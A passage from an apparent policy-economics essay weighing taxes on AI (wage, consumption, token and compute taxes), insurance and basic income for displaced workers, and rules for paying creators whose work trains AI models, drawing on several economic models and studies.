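(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε is how strongly people cut their hours when a tax takes more of their pay. If ε is 0.5 and a third of income goes to capital, roughly its share today, a tax on wages can raise at most 50% of output. If two-thirds went to capital, the maximum would be 29%, which would require an 86% tax on wages. If nine-tenths went to capital, the maximum would be under 10%. All US taxes together now raise about 25% of output.

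The formula gives revenue relative to output, so taxes on wages could still bring in more dollars if AI made the economy much larger. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, describe forecasts by Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner in which AI improves the federal budget in every scenario. Debt relative to GDP improves most when workers lose jobs and the gains go to the wealthy. This can be consistent with Korinek and Lockwood's warning, because a lightly taxed share of a much bigger economy can bring in more than a heavily taxed share of a small one. Even so, the most optimistic scenario leaves federal debt at about 126% of GDP in 2056, up from 101% today, so growth alone would not pay for new benefits.

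### Taxing spending, rent or investment

Korinek and Lockwood's next choice is a tax on consumption, such as the value-added tax (VAT) that most rich countries charge. With a 25% consumption tax, $100 buys $80 worth of goods, whether the money came from wages, dividends or selling shares. They show that this is equivalent to a 20% tax on wages plus a one-off 20% tax on existing wealth. Nvidia's shareholders would therefore pay the tax when they spent their gains.

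A consumption tax also doesn't reduce the reward for saving. If $100 doubles in ten years, a saver facing the 25% tax can buy $80 of goods now or $160 later, still twice as much. A 50% tax on investment income would leave her $150 later instead of $200, which gives her a reason to spend now and invest less.

Poorer households spend nearly all their income, so a consumption tax takes a larger share of their income than of richer households' income. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the government offsets this by paying everyone an equal sum. Replacing all US taxes with a consumption tax would require a rate of about 37.5%, and at such rates more people would pay cash or do jobs themselves to avoid the tax. An owner who reinvested nearly everything would pay little tax.

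They consider the extreme case of that last problem, an economy in which AI systems own the capital and reinvest most of the output in more AI. The government then has to tax the capital itself. In their simplest model the best yearly rate is 1 − β, where β is the weight people give to consumption next year compared with this year. A typical β of 0.96 gives 4%. With other plausible assumptions, including capital that returns 20% a year, they get about 11%, so the model is a poor guide to an actual rate. It does show that the share of the AI's growth people should take now depends on how patient they are.

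Taxing rent, the return above what investors require, distorts investment less than taxing the whole return. Suppose investors will build a data centre only if it earns them 10% a year, and they expect 11%. A 20% tax on the whole return would leave 8.8%, and nobody would build it. A 50% tax on the part above 10% would leave 10.5%, and the project would go ahead. In practice, an 11% return may only compensate investors for the risk of earning nothing. A government can deal with this by letting firms deduct their spending immediately and by sharing their losses as well as their gains. At a 21% rate, that would have meant paying OpenAI about $4.4 billion towards its 2025 operating loss, which few voters would accept.

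Korinek and Lockwood apply the same distinction to the usual proposals for AI:

| Proposal | What it falls on | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Robot tax | Owning or operating machines | Discourages investment; better kept for an economy that AI systems dominate |
| Compute tax | Computers and chips | The same, and like taxing steel in the industrial revolution |
| Token tax | Text and images a model generates | Sound if only consumers pay it |
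| Tax on digital services | Subscriptions and purchases | Sound, and can use existing VAT systems |
| Public wealth funds | Not a tax; the public owns shares | Useful insurance, since returns rise if AI succeeds |

The public fund they approve of would invest tax revenue. A rule that takes half of every new share issue, as Sanders's bill would, still discourages investment. They also mention Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz's argument that a tax on machines that replace workers could push companies towards tools that make workers more productive. Such a tax works only while human labour is still valuable. A robot tax also needs a definition of a robot, and an expert interviewed for Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* doubted that anyone could provide one.

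### Metering and auditing tokens

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and two colleagues introduced a token tax bill, the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), in August 2026. It would charge large AI companies the higher of 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their revenue from AI services and some dealings with affiliated companies. Those rates apply while unemployment is 5% or less and rise if unemployment goes higher, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). PolicyRisk notes that the bill's unemployment measure includes people who have given up looking for work. The money would fund public jobs in areas such as housing, child care and elder care.

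Labs already count tokens to bill their largest customers, as supporters of the legislation argued in The American Prospect. In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose adding a percentage to those customers' bills. At 10%, the government would collect ten cents on each dollar of tokens sold. For these sales, a tax office mostly needs the invoices, as with any sales tax. Token counts matter more when tokens have no separate price, as in a flat monthly subscription, or when the lab uses its own model.

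A lab also has reason to overstate usage to its customers and understate it to the government. Software can split the same sentence into tokens in several ways, and customers never see much of the working text they pay for. Irwin and colleagues propose three checks. First, the cloud company that runs the model compares the lab's count with its own logs. If that fails, the tax office charges a standard amount based on average use of that type of model, much as Norway has used standard prices to tax oil. As a last resort, auditors inspect how the model generates its output. They concede that nobody has yet solved the technical problems with the first two checks, so for now a government would need the third, which is the most intrusive.

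A company that downloads an open-weight model, which anyone can run on their own computers, has no usage bill to tax and may not use a cloud company. Irwin and colleagues suggest tracking advanced chips through an international register. Rep. Greg Casar's bill would instead tax the company that runs the model, but only if it does so to cut its workforce costs, according to his office's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), so someone would have to decide why the company was using the model.

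A fixed charge per token has the same flaw as Raghavan and Schneier's fee per word, and falling prices make it worse. According to The AI Daily Brief, token prices have fallen about 200-fold a year for two years. At that rate, a charge that began at 10% of the price would be twenty times the price a year later. Irwin and colleagues prefer taxing tokens to taxing computation, because better software can halve the computation needed for an answer without changing the number of tokens. That advantage mostly applies to a fixed charge, because their own percentage tax would raise less per token if labs passed on their savings as lower prices.

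### The burden on productive use

Much AI is used to produce other goods and services. If a hospital uses AI to read scans, a token tax makes treating patients more expensive. If the hospital's software supplier also uses AI, the supplier's price already includes the tax, and the hospital pays it again on its own use. A company that does everything in-house pays it once. Gordon and Patel add that the tax's aims of reducing AI use and raising revenue conflict, because a tax that sharply reduces AI use raises little money.

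Korinek and Lockwood avoid this by exempting business customers from the token tax. But that would remove most of Anthropic's sales from the tax, and a student with a chatbot subscription would pay it while a firm that replaced its call centre with AI would not. They answer that the firm's savings eventually become lower prices or higher profits, which a general consumption tax reaches when somebody spends them. On that reasoning, the general tax leaves little need for a separate one on tokens.

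Casar wants to tax business use of AI because the tax would make layoffs less attractive. His supporters have a point that the existing tax system favours automation. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that US taxes take more than 25% of the return to labour, against about 5% for equipment and software. A firm may therefore automate a job even when a person would do it at lower cost before tax. Cutting payroll taxes or reducing write-offs for equipment would correct that bias without counting tokens.

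The bill would also raise little at first. Three per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue at their third-quarter rate is about $3.2 billion a year, enough for 65,000 public jobs at $50,000 each. Google and other large companies would add to that. By comparison, a one-point rise in the US unemployment rate puts about 1.7 million people out of work. If AI caused that rise, AI revenue and the tax rate would both probably be much higher by then. An unrelated recession would also raise the tax rate.

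Ending existing tax breaks could raise larger sums. Ramzanali (2026) reports in *34 Ways to Tax AI* that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, while the leading AI labs paid no federal corporate income tax because they made no profit. Some of the $75 billion comes from faster write-offs for equipment, which mostly postpone tax rather than cancel it. Senator Ron Wyden has proposed ending several of these breaks for data centres and taxing their operators' receipts. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that analysts at the Tax Foundation, a research group that generally favours lower taxes, object that this could push construction overseas.

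Well-paid AI engineers may have to contribute too. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, model an economy in which people build the AI that replaces other workers. Early on, even a monopoly AI company earns too little profit to compensate displaced workers, so the government must also tax the engineers AI companies compete to hire. Later, profits are large enough. The tax rate on engineers first rises and then falls as AI improves if the aim is only to keep displaced workers at their old standard of living, but it keeps rising if everyone is to gain equally. These results assume that people work the same hours whatever the tax, so they understate the economic cost of taxing engineers.

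### Insurance for people who lose work

| Scheme | Who qualifies | What it pays | Administration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment insurance | Employees who lose a job through no fault of their own and earned enough beforehand | About half of previous pay up to a cap, usually for at most 26 weeks | State agencies |
| Wage insurance | Displaced workers who take a lower-paid job | Part of the gap, for example half, up to $10,000 over two years | States already hold wage records; a small federal programme has existed |
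| Retraining | Displaced workers who enrol in an approved course | Tuition, sometimes living costs | Local job centres and colleges |
| Universal basic income | Every adult | The same sum, for example $1,000 a month | Tax and Social Security records, which miss some people |

Unemployment insurance is the quickest to expand, because every state already runs it and collects payroll taxes from employers to fund it. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants to use some of the revenue from AI taxes to strengthen it, according to Common Dreams. The maximum weekly payment varies widely by state, and in Massachusetts it is several times that in Mississippi. The standard scheme also excludes the self-employed, so the illustrator would get nothing when her commissions stopped. Congress covered freelancers temporarily in 2020 and 2021, but states could not easily check their incomes. The Government Accountability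 Office later estimated fraud across all the pandemic unemployment programmes at $100 billion to $135 billion.

Benefits that end after six months cover only part of the loss. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found in 1993 that long-serving workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs in mass layoffs were still earning about 25% less than expected more than five years later. Wage insurance covers some of this gap. If the call-centre worker earned $40,000 and takes a job at $30,000, a scheme that pays half the difference gives her $5,000 a year.

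The best evidence on wage insurance comes from Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive, who studied American workers displaced by foreign trade. Only workers aged 50 or over could claim it, so the researchers compared people who lost jobs just before and just after turning 50. Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years, and earned about $18,000 more over four years. The researchers estimate that the scheme paid for itself through higher taxes and lower benefits. A Canadian experiment in the 1990s, which assigned displaced workers at random, found a smaller effect. An offer to cover 75% of lost earnings raised the share in full-time work within six months by about four percentage points.

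Both schemes served people who could find other jobs. Wage insurance pays nothing to a translator who cannot find work, and if AI displaced millions at once, more applicants would compete for the same vacancies.

Wage insurance is cheap compared with the other proposals in this debate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 2.6 million people who lost jobs they had held for at least three years between 2021 and 2023. Paying each of them the full $10,000 would have averaged under $9 billion a year, or about 8% of the two labs' current revenue.

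The evidence on retraining is mixed. A randomised trial of US federal job centres, published in the late 2010s, found little sign that offering people money for training raised their earnings. Workers displaced by AI may also retrain for an occupation that is automated next. Congress has moved cautiously. Osmonbekov reports on a bipartisan Senate bill to study a rapid retraining programme and a House bill to refund employers 30% of AI training costs, up to $2,500 per worker a year.

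### What a basic income would cost

A payment of $1,000 a month to each of about 270 million US adults would cost $3.24 trillion a year, more than 60% of what the federal government collected in 2025. At their third-quarter rate, OpenAI and Anthropic have combined revenue of $108 billion a year, which would fund the payments for 12 days if the government took all of it. Nvidia's entire revenue, some of which comes out of that $108 billion, would fund them for about seven more weeks.

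The net cost is lower, because many people would pay for their own cheque through taxes. Americans spend roughly $20 trillion a year on consumption, so a tax of about 16% on all of it would cover the payments. The average adult, who spends $74,000, would pay $12,000 in tax and receive $12,000. People who spent less would gain, and people who spent more would lose. Combining a tax and payments in this way is close to what Korinek and Lockwood model, and a basic income on this scale would need something like it whatever happened to AI companies. A data tax would have the same difficulty raising enough.

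Sending the money is comparatively easy. In 2020 the Internal Revenue Service made about 159 million pandemic payments within ten weeks of the law passing, though it struggled to find people who did not file tax returns.

OpenResearch, a non-profit that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, helped to fund, ran the largest recent US test of regular cash payments. Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and their colleagues recruited 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 with low or moderate incomes in Texas and Illinois. A random 1,000 received $1,000 a month for three years from late 2020, and the other 2,000 received $50 a month for comparison. By the revised estimates, the payments lowered recipients' other income by about $2,000 a year and made them about four percentage points less likely to be in the labour market. Recipients and their partners each worked one to two hours less a week. Recipients spent more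 on food, rent and transport, but did not find better jobs. Their stress and hunger fell in the first year, but these effects then faded.

Recipients still came out well ahead, gaining $12,000 a year and giving up about $2,000 of it. The study cannot show what happens when the payments are permanent, or when recipients' taxes rise to fund them. In 2017 and 2018 Finland tested something closer to insurance, giving 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people €560 a month in place of basic benefits and letting them keep it if they found work. In the second year they worked about six days more than other unemployed people, though a change in benefit rules that year makes the cause uncertain. Alaska's dividend has had similarly modest effects on work.

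Lower employment would also matter less if AI left few jobs worth doing. Korinek and Lockwood cite earlier work by Korinek showing that requiring people to work for their payments would then help only if work has benefits they don't take into account, such as keeping them connected to others. Casar's public jobs rest on the assumption that work has such benefits.

### Proving that AI took the job

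A benefit only for people displaced by AI would cost much less than a basic income, but an official would have to establish why each person lost their job. The United States spent decades doing this for workers who lost jobs to imports, through Trade Adjustment Assistance, which Congress created in 1962. The first rules required proof that a tariff cut was the major cause, and the government did not approve a single group of workers until late 1969. Congress relaxed the test in 1974 to require only that imports had contributed "importantly". Workers, their union or their employer filed a petition, and a Labor Department investigator examined the firm's sales, its customers and the relevant imports.

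Some investigators approved similar petitions more readily than others, so whether a group of workers qualified depended partly on which investigator it happened to get. Hyman used this variation in a separate study of about 300,000 workers. Workers whose groups won approval gave up about $10,000 in income while retraining but earned about $50,000 more over ten years, though their yearly advantage had disappeared by the end. An earlier evaluation for the Labor Department compared participants with similar unemployed workers and found that participants still earned less in the fourth year. Hyman's design is more convincing, since participants in the earlier study may have had worse prospects than the comparison group from the start.

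Trade Adjustment Assistance also missed most of the people it was meant for. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that for every extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker, government payments in a local area rose by about $58 per person. Only 23 cents of that came through Trade Adjustment Assistance. The rest came mainly through programmes not tied to trade, such as disability and medical benefits. Congress let the programme's authority lapse in July 2022, and the Labor Department stopped approving new groups of workers.

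Job losses from AI would be harder to trace than those from trade. Trade investigators could look up imports by product, but there is no similar record of firms replacing paralegals with AI subscriptions. Firms may also expand their output without hiring. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in 2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed ones. People who were never hired have no former employer to name in a petition. The illustrator's customers may each have several reasons for ordering less.

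One of the bills that Osmonbekov lists would require large employers to report layoffs related to AI. Employers might blame AI to impress investors, or deny its role if the report led to a tax. Insurance that covered every displaced worker would avoid the need to determine whether AI caused each layoff. It would also cover some people who lost their jobs for other reasons, but this seems a minor drawback because they have lost just as much.

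### Objections and replies

Any government can cut a transfer that an earlier one created. In 2021 the United States expanded its child tax credit, and child poverty fell to 5.2%, by the measure that counts such benefits. The expansion then expired, and the rate rose to 12.4% in 2022. Irwin and colleagues add that a state living on AI revenue may stop caring about its citizens, as some oil states have. They overstate how poor people in those oil states are, but a government that doesn't need its people's taxes does have less reason to listen to them.

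Defenders of social insurance can point to Social Security, which has lasted since 1935, partly because workers pay in and feel they have earned their benefits. That feeling protects the program politically but not legally, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1960 that workers have no property right to future benefits. If AI companies alone paid for the insurance, workers would not feel they had earned it, which is a reason to collect some of the money through ordinary payroll contributions. Payments to data contributors are not secure either, since one appeals court ruling on fair use could end most of them.

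Authors also object that insurance treats them as unlucky when they think someone has wronged them. A novelist whose books a lab copied without permission gets nothing unless she loses work, and then gets the same as anyone else. But she can still sue, and could receive both damages and benefits. The objection would be much stronger if Congress offered labs immunity from such suits in return for the tax. American states made a similar bargain in the 1910s, when injured workers gave up the right to sue their employers in exchange for smaller but certain compensation.

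National insurance also excludes people abroad, as Sanders's payments would. A Kenyan who loses translation work to a model built in California has no claim on the US Treasury. Taxing AI where customers use it would at least let Kenya fund some insurance, and Kenya already charges VAT on digital services from foreign companies. Irwin and colleagues count taxing AI where it is used as a main advantage of token taxes, though these taxes, like a fee on AI output, would raise little in poor countries. The United States has threatened tariffs against countries that tax its technology companies. Irwin and colleagues suggest that groups of countries act together, as the EU did on data protection.

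## Who gains and who loses under each scheme

To compare the splitting rules, suppose AI companies paid $10 billion a year into one pool. That is about 9% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized third-quarter revenue. It is also nearly 15 times the total value of the deals Jia and colleagues found prices for, excluding those with revenue sharing.

### One pool, nine ways to split it

| Rule | Who shares the pool | Payment a year |
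|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, United States | 340 million residents | $29 each |
| Equal shares, worldwide | 8.3 billion people | $1.20 each |
| By volume of text | Writers of 15 trillion tokens | $89 for a 100,000-word book; $33 for a forum user who wrote 50,000 tokens |
| By volume, weighted as in GPT-3's training mixture | The same writers | $106 for the book; $24 for the forum user |
| Equally by title | Owners of the 482,460 books in the Anthropic settlement | $20,700 a title, or about $10,400 for an author who splits it with a publisher |
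| By sales | A million authors | $70,000 on average for the top 100,000; $3,300 for the other 900,000 |
| By plays, as on Spotify in 2024 | Musicians | More than $1 million for each of about 1,500 artists; $6,000 for the artist ranked 100,000th |
| By loss | A million displaced workers | $10,000 each |
| Invest the pool and pay out only the returns | 340 million US residents | $1.50 each in the first year; $29 after 20 years |

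Payment by volume depends on how much text the lab counts. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a public collection of web pages that held 15 trillion tokens at release. Dividing $10 billion by that number gives a fifteenth of a cent per token, so a 100,000-word book, which has about 133,000 tokens, would earn about $89. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) reports that FineWeb has since grown past 18.5 trillion tokens, which would lower the payment to about $72. At the 30 trillion tokens that *UltraX* (2026) gives for RedPajama-v2, another public collection, the book would earn about $44, half the first amount, because someone else had gathered more web pages.

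The row for sales is based on a 2018 survey of British writers by CREATe, a copyright research centre in Glasgow, in which the top 10% earned about 70% of the profession's income. Income in music is just as unequal. Spotify paid out about $10 billion in 2024, so its figures show how a pool of this size is divided when plays decide each share, though labels take a cut before artists are paid. Newcomers do worst under such a rule. The British society PRS for Music paid out £1.07 billion in 2025, and the 4,541 writers it paid for the first time shared £1.96 million, an average of about £430 each, according to RadioToday's *PRS payouts rise as more music earns royalties*.

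Any rule that needs a register of works also costs more to run. GEMA's costs were 14.1% of its income in 2025, and the same share of this pool would be $1.4 billion.

Payments depend more on who qualifies than on any refinement of the formula. The title rule pays so much only because few books qualify. If it covered all of the roughly seven million books that Anthropic downloaded, each would earn about $1,400. If a million authors shared the pool equally, each would get $10,000, the same as each of a million displaced workers would get.

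The last row assumes that the investments return 5% a year after inflation and that the fund pays out the whole return. After 20 years the fund would hold $200 billion and could keep paying $29 per person a year even if the charge on AI companies ended.

### The illustrator, the call-centre worker and the child

| | By volume | By sales, among a million authors and artists | Equal US shares | Displaced workers |
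|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrator with 500 pictures online | $1,000 | $3,300 | $29 | $10,000, if the scheme covers the self-employed |
| Call-centre worker | Nothing | Nothing | $29 | $10,000 |
| Child born after training | Nothing | Nothing | $29 | Nothing |
| Kenyan annotator who writes answers | $667 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The illustrator's $1,000 assumes that the whole pool goes to pictures. LAION-5B, a public dataset that developers have used to train image models, lists about 5 billion captioned images, so each picture would earn $2 a year. That is more than the few cents a picture that stock libraries have received, but if she has lost $20,000 a year in commissions, the $1,000 replaces a twentieth of them. The sales rule gives her more, provided she has joined a collecting society and still sells something, but it is based on past sales, so her share shrinks as her sales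 collapse.

The call-centre worker earned $40,000 a year, so $29 is about an hour and a half of her old pay. Payment by volume would give her nothing because her employer holds the recordings of her calls. Only payment based on loss would give her a sum she would notice, and that sum assumes a million claimants. If five million people qualified, each would get $2,000.

The child collects $29 a year for as long as the charge lasts, or about $520 in total if it lasts until the child is 18. The invested pool suits the child better because its payments grow over time and would continue if a later government stopped taxing AI companies, though not if it spent the fund.

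Data annotators, who label, rank or write examples for later stages of training, have usually signed away any rights in what they produce. Time magazine reported in 2023 that Kenyans who labelled violent and abusive text for OpenAI took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. A volume rule that counted annotators' work would pay $667 a year to someone who writes 3,000 words every working day, but almost nothing to a colleague who spends the same hours choosing the better of two answers, because a click contains hardly any text. Better hourly pay would help both more than any rule in the table.

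People in poorer countries do badly under nearly every rule. An equal worldwide share is worth less than one hour of those annotators' wages. American dividends and insurance would not reach people abroad. A volume rule can cross borders, but most of the money would go to people who write in English. FineWeb is an English collection, and its companion, FineWeb-2, has roughly 3 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 other languages, according to *EngGPT2* (2026). If a lab paid for both by volume, writers of English would share $8.6 billion and writers of all the other languages would share about $1.4 billion. Under equal worldwide shares, India alone would receive about $1.75 billion. Many Indians and Kenyans write in English, so the gap between countries is smaller than the gap between languages, but it is still large.

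### How payment can cost creators their customers

These sums treat everyone's behaviour as fixed, but a payment also changes the prices companies set and the work creators choose to do. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a stock-photo site that sells photographers' pictures alongside pictures made by an AI it trained on their work.

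Two photographers sell on the site, and one is better than the other. Customers' tastes are spread evenly along a line between the two styles. What a customer gains from a picture is

gain = quality − price − distance from her taste

The AI has learned from both photographers, so it can match any taste exactly. Its quality is the average of the two photographers' quality, plus whatever quality it had before training on their work. The site sets one price for all photographers' pictures and another for AI pictures. Photographers receive a fixed share of the sales of their own pictures, 30% in the paper's examples, and have to cover the cost of staying on the site. A photographer who leaves takes her data with her, and the AI gets worse.

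Luo and colleagues compare two arrangements. In one, photographers who sell on the site must let it train on their work, and the site keeps all the AI's revenue. In the other, they can opt out of training, and those who stay in split 30% of the AI's revenue equally. The table applies the paper's formulas to its illustrative values, scaled to 1,000 customers. A perfectly matched picture is worth $70 from the better photographer, $40 from the weaker one and $55 from the AI.

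| | Before AI | AI, no payment for data | AI, with payment for data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a photographer's picture | $27.50 | $35.10 | $62.50 |
| Price of an AI picture | – | $55 | $55 |
| Weaker photographer's sales | 125 | 49 | 0 |
| Better photographer's sales | 425 | 349 | 75 |
| AI sales | – | 602 | 925 |
| Weaker photographer's income after costs | $500 | $0 | $7,100 |
| Better photographer's income after costs | $2,600 | $2,800 | $8,100 |
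| Site's profit | $10,600 | $42,900 | $38,900 |
| Customers' gain | $9,800 | $6,200 | $300 |
| Total surplus | $23,500 | $51,900 | $54,400 |

**Without payment.** The site would like to sell more AI pictures because it keeps the full $55 on each. But the weaker photographer earns money only from her own sales and needs about $516 to cover her costs. The site therefore holds photographers' prices down to $35.10, at which she sells 49 pictures and earns just enough. If it charged more, she would lose customers and leave, taking her data with her.

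With payment, each photographer receives about $7,600 from the AI's sales, far more than the weaker one needs to stay. The site therefore no longer has to preserve her sales to keep her. It raises the price of photographers' pictures to $62.50, above the price of an AI picture. Only the customers whose tastes are closest to the better photographer's still buy from a person, so the weaker photographer sells nothing, though the payment leaves her earning more than she ever did.

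Total surplus, the combined gains of customers, photographers and the site, rises because more customers get a picture that matches their taste, even though the AI is no better or cheaper than before. Customers lose because the site charges exactly what an AI picture is worth to them, so customers who switch to AI gain nothing. Customers were already worse off than before the AI arrived, because the site had raised photographers' prices once.

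The difference between paying and not paying photographers for data grows as the AI improves. Without payment, the site raises the price of AI pictures, while the photographers' prices and sales stay the same. With payment, it also raises the photographers' prices, until in this example an AI picture is worth $70 and nobody buys from a person. Both photographers still earn more as the AI improves, but only from supplying data.

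In this example, the site makes $4,000 less when it pays for data, so it would not choose to pay. When photographers' costs are higher, keeping them in business through their own sales becomes expensive, so the site may prefer to pay for data.

### The assumptions behind the result

The result depends first on photographers being able to withdraw their data. That assumption is reasonable for a licence that has to be renewed, or for a site that needs a constant supply of new pictures, but not for a lab that already has a novelist's books and a finished model. Such a lab has no reason to protect her sales, whether or not it pays her. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that permanent rights would weaken the effect.

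The model also assumes that one company sets the price of both human and AI work. Shutterstock and Adobe do this, but OpenAI doesn't set the price of novels. A lab that pays authors under a collective licence could not raise book prices to push readers towards its chatbot, so the finding doesn't apply to most of the licensing schemes in this debate.

Another assumption is that customers can get the AI to match any taste without effort. If prompting takes effort, the weaker photographer can win customers back. In the example above, that happens only when a customer would value the effort at about $36 per picture, which is a lot for a $55 product.

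The equal split also keeps the weaker photographer in business, though it looks unfair to the better one. If the site instead paid according to how much each photographer improved the AI, and the weaker one's pictures helped very little, her share might not cover her costs. The photographers in the model cannot choose how good their work is, so the model can't show whether people would keep making good pictures that nobody buys directly.

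Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, finds a better result than Luo and colleagues with a scheme that pays for new work an audience wants instead of past work used as training material. In his model, creators on a platform either make work by hand, at a cost, or generate it with AI for free. The AI produces too much of some kinds of content and too little of others, so audiences lose interest. Although the platform cannot tell which work is human, it can pay some creators extra in a way that makes high-value work worth producing by hand. This raises both the amount of human work and the platform's profit. A scheme that aims to keep people creating should probably look more like his.

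### Peukert's comparison of copyright rules

Peukert (2025), in *The economics of copyright and AI*, a study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, looks at the whole market instead of one site. He asks which copyright rule leaves users, AI companies and creators best off in total. The value of AI to users in his model is

A = σ^γ × D × μ^m

Here D is the stock of existing works and σ is the share of them that companies may use. μ is the number of new works divided by the number needed to replace outdated material, capped at 1. Peukert sets γ at 2.88, so losing access to a tenth of all works would cut the value of AI by about 26%. He sets m at 0.5, so a shortage of new works would lower that value but not eliminate it.

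He then fills in the numbers from American data. A survey experiment by Erik Brynjolfsson and Avinash Collis put the benefit that Americans get from AI, beyond what they pay for it, at $97 billion a year. The results, in billions of dollars a year, are:

| Rule | Users | Creators, after the cost of new work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory licence at the best rate | 96.7 | 0.003 | 98.8 |
| Licensing market with equal bargaining power | 54.9 | 32.2 | 84.6 |
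| Free use of everything | Nearly all of the total | Nothing | 79.8 |
| Free use unless the owner opts out | Nearly all of the total | Nothing | 73.9 |
| Licensing market run to suit creators | 25.0 | 43.0 | 63.6 |

In the model, a statutory licence does best because it gives AI companies access to all works and pays creators a royalty just large enough to keep new work coming. In a licensing market, some works are unavailable, and creators bargain for far more than they need to keep working, so prices rise and some users stop using AI. Free use gives companies access to all existing works but provides no money for new ones. Adding an opt-out is worse than plain free use, because companies lose access to some works and creators still get no money.

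Most of the gap between the statutory licence and free use comes from Peukert's estimate that creators who receive nothing produce about 21% less. In the model, total benefit rises with the square of A, which makes it proportional to the supply of new work when m is 0.5. A 21% fall in new work therefore cuts the benefit by about 21%, or some $20 billion, while bringing the work back costs only $2.2 billion. Those two figures favour paying creators, but the case is much weaker if AI would stay nearly as useful without the missing fifth.

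The licence leaves creators as a group with only $3 million after the cost of the extra work. Peukert intends this, because he thinks the purpose of payment is to encourage new work, and paying for old work cannot produce more of it. An author who wants compensation for books that labs have already used would get far more from a licensing market, at users' expense. That helps explain why the Parliament, three months after receiving the study, opposed a flat-rate licence that nobody could refuse.

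### Who bears the royalty

Users would pay nearly all of it. The price of AI in Peukert's model is

p = A × (1 − κ) / (1 − κr)

where r is the royalty as a share of revenue and κ measures how competitive the AI market is, with 1 meaning perfect competition. Peukert uses 0.988. Creators receive $2.2 billion at the best rate and the companies keep $2.3 billion, so the royalty is roughly half of sales. With r at 0.5 the price of AI nearly doubles, and what companies keep on each sale hardly changes. Competition had already cut their margins so thin that they could not absorb the charge.

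The rate would be very different today. Peukert set his model to match American revenue of about $2.25 billion, while OpenAI and Anthropic now take in $108 billion a year worldwide. A 2% royalty on that would raise as much as his 50% did. If users' benefits and the cost of new work have also grown, the right rate is between 2% and 50%, but nobody has worked it out.

Peukert says the ranking could change if the market had only a few large AI companies with high margins, if collecting societies were expensive to run, or if creators' output depended little on pay. Each condition would make the royalty more costly to society, and the best rate could then fall close to zero, which amounts to free use. He also finds that a rate slightly too low does more harm than one slightly too high, because a low rate directly reduces new work, while a small excess mostly moves money from users to creators.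 He advises regulators to err on the high side, which suits creators but assumes that regulators know roughly where the right rate is.

### Do creators stop when AI trains on their work?

Peukert draws on four studies of online image platforms. The most relevant, which he wrote with four colleagues, is about Unsplash, a photo site that released its users' pictures for commercial AI research. Uploads by photographers whose pictures were included fell by about 20% relative to those of other photographers, and new pictures became less varied. Lin found that output fell by 21% on a platform that trained AI on its artists' work but stayed level on a comparison platform. Huang, Fu and Ghose found that one platform lost contributions after it introduced generative AI, while a rival that banned AI gained them. Goldberg and Lam found that non-AI images fell by about 20% after a stock-photo marketplace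 began to accept AI-generated ones.

The figures are similar, but they measure different things. Goldberg and Lam observed competition from AI images, which paying for training data would not remove. The rival platform's gains in the third study suggest that some artists moved there instead of stopping, so the loss across all platforms may be smaller than 20%. None of the four studies can show why people cut back.

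The Unsplash result is also hard to use as an argument for a royalty, because Unsplash gives pictures away and most of its photographers upload for recognition or pleasure. People who leave because a company exploited their gift may not come back for a few dollars a year. Peukert cites research on volunteers and blood donors in which payment displaced the wish to help. He also cites evidence that artists spend more time on their art when they expect to earn more from it, and that parts of Italy produced more and better operas after Napoleon's rule brought them copyright. Payment would probably motivate professional illustrators, but it may displace forum users' wish to help.

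The royalty would also have to reach people who might otherwise stop, which a split by past sales mostly fails to do.

### The originality penalty

Farboodi, Golrezaei and Shahshahani (2026), in *Market Design for AI*, doubt that ownership alone would lead creators to produce good work, even if licensing cost nothing to arrange. In their model, each creator's work is an imperfect answer to a question, and more effort makes it more accurate. One AI company buys and combines everyone's answers, and as the only buyer it sets the price.

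The quality of the combined answer is exactly half of what would be best for society. Suppose, for example, that a unit of quality is worth $100 to the company, and each further unit costs creators steadily more to produce. If the company offers $100 a unit, it gets a lot of quality but makes no profit. If it offers $50, it gets half as much quality and keeps $50 on each unit, which is the most profitable choice. The other half is lost because the company is the only buyer, so competition between labs or joint bargaining by creators would do more to recover it than stronger copyright.

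The price falls further when creators' work is similar. With 100 creators whose errors have a correlation of 0.1, one person's extra quality is worth only about 9% of what it would be worth if the creators' work were unrelated, because the other 99 have already supplied most of what it adds. Acemoglu and his co-authors found this effect for personal data, and it is applied here to creative work.

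In the model, the originality penalty appears when some creators follow the crowd and share a common bias, while others mostly avoid it. Followers produce almost as much quality as would be best for society, because their work overlaps so much that even an ideal planner would not ask them for much effort. Original creators produce only about half the quality that would be best, and this shortfall is the penalty. They may still earn more per unit than followers.

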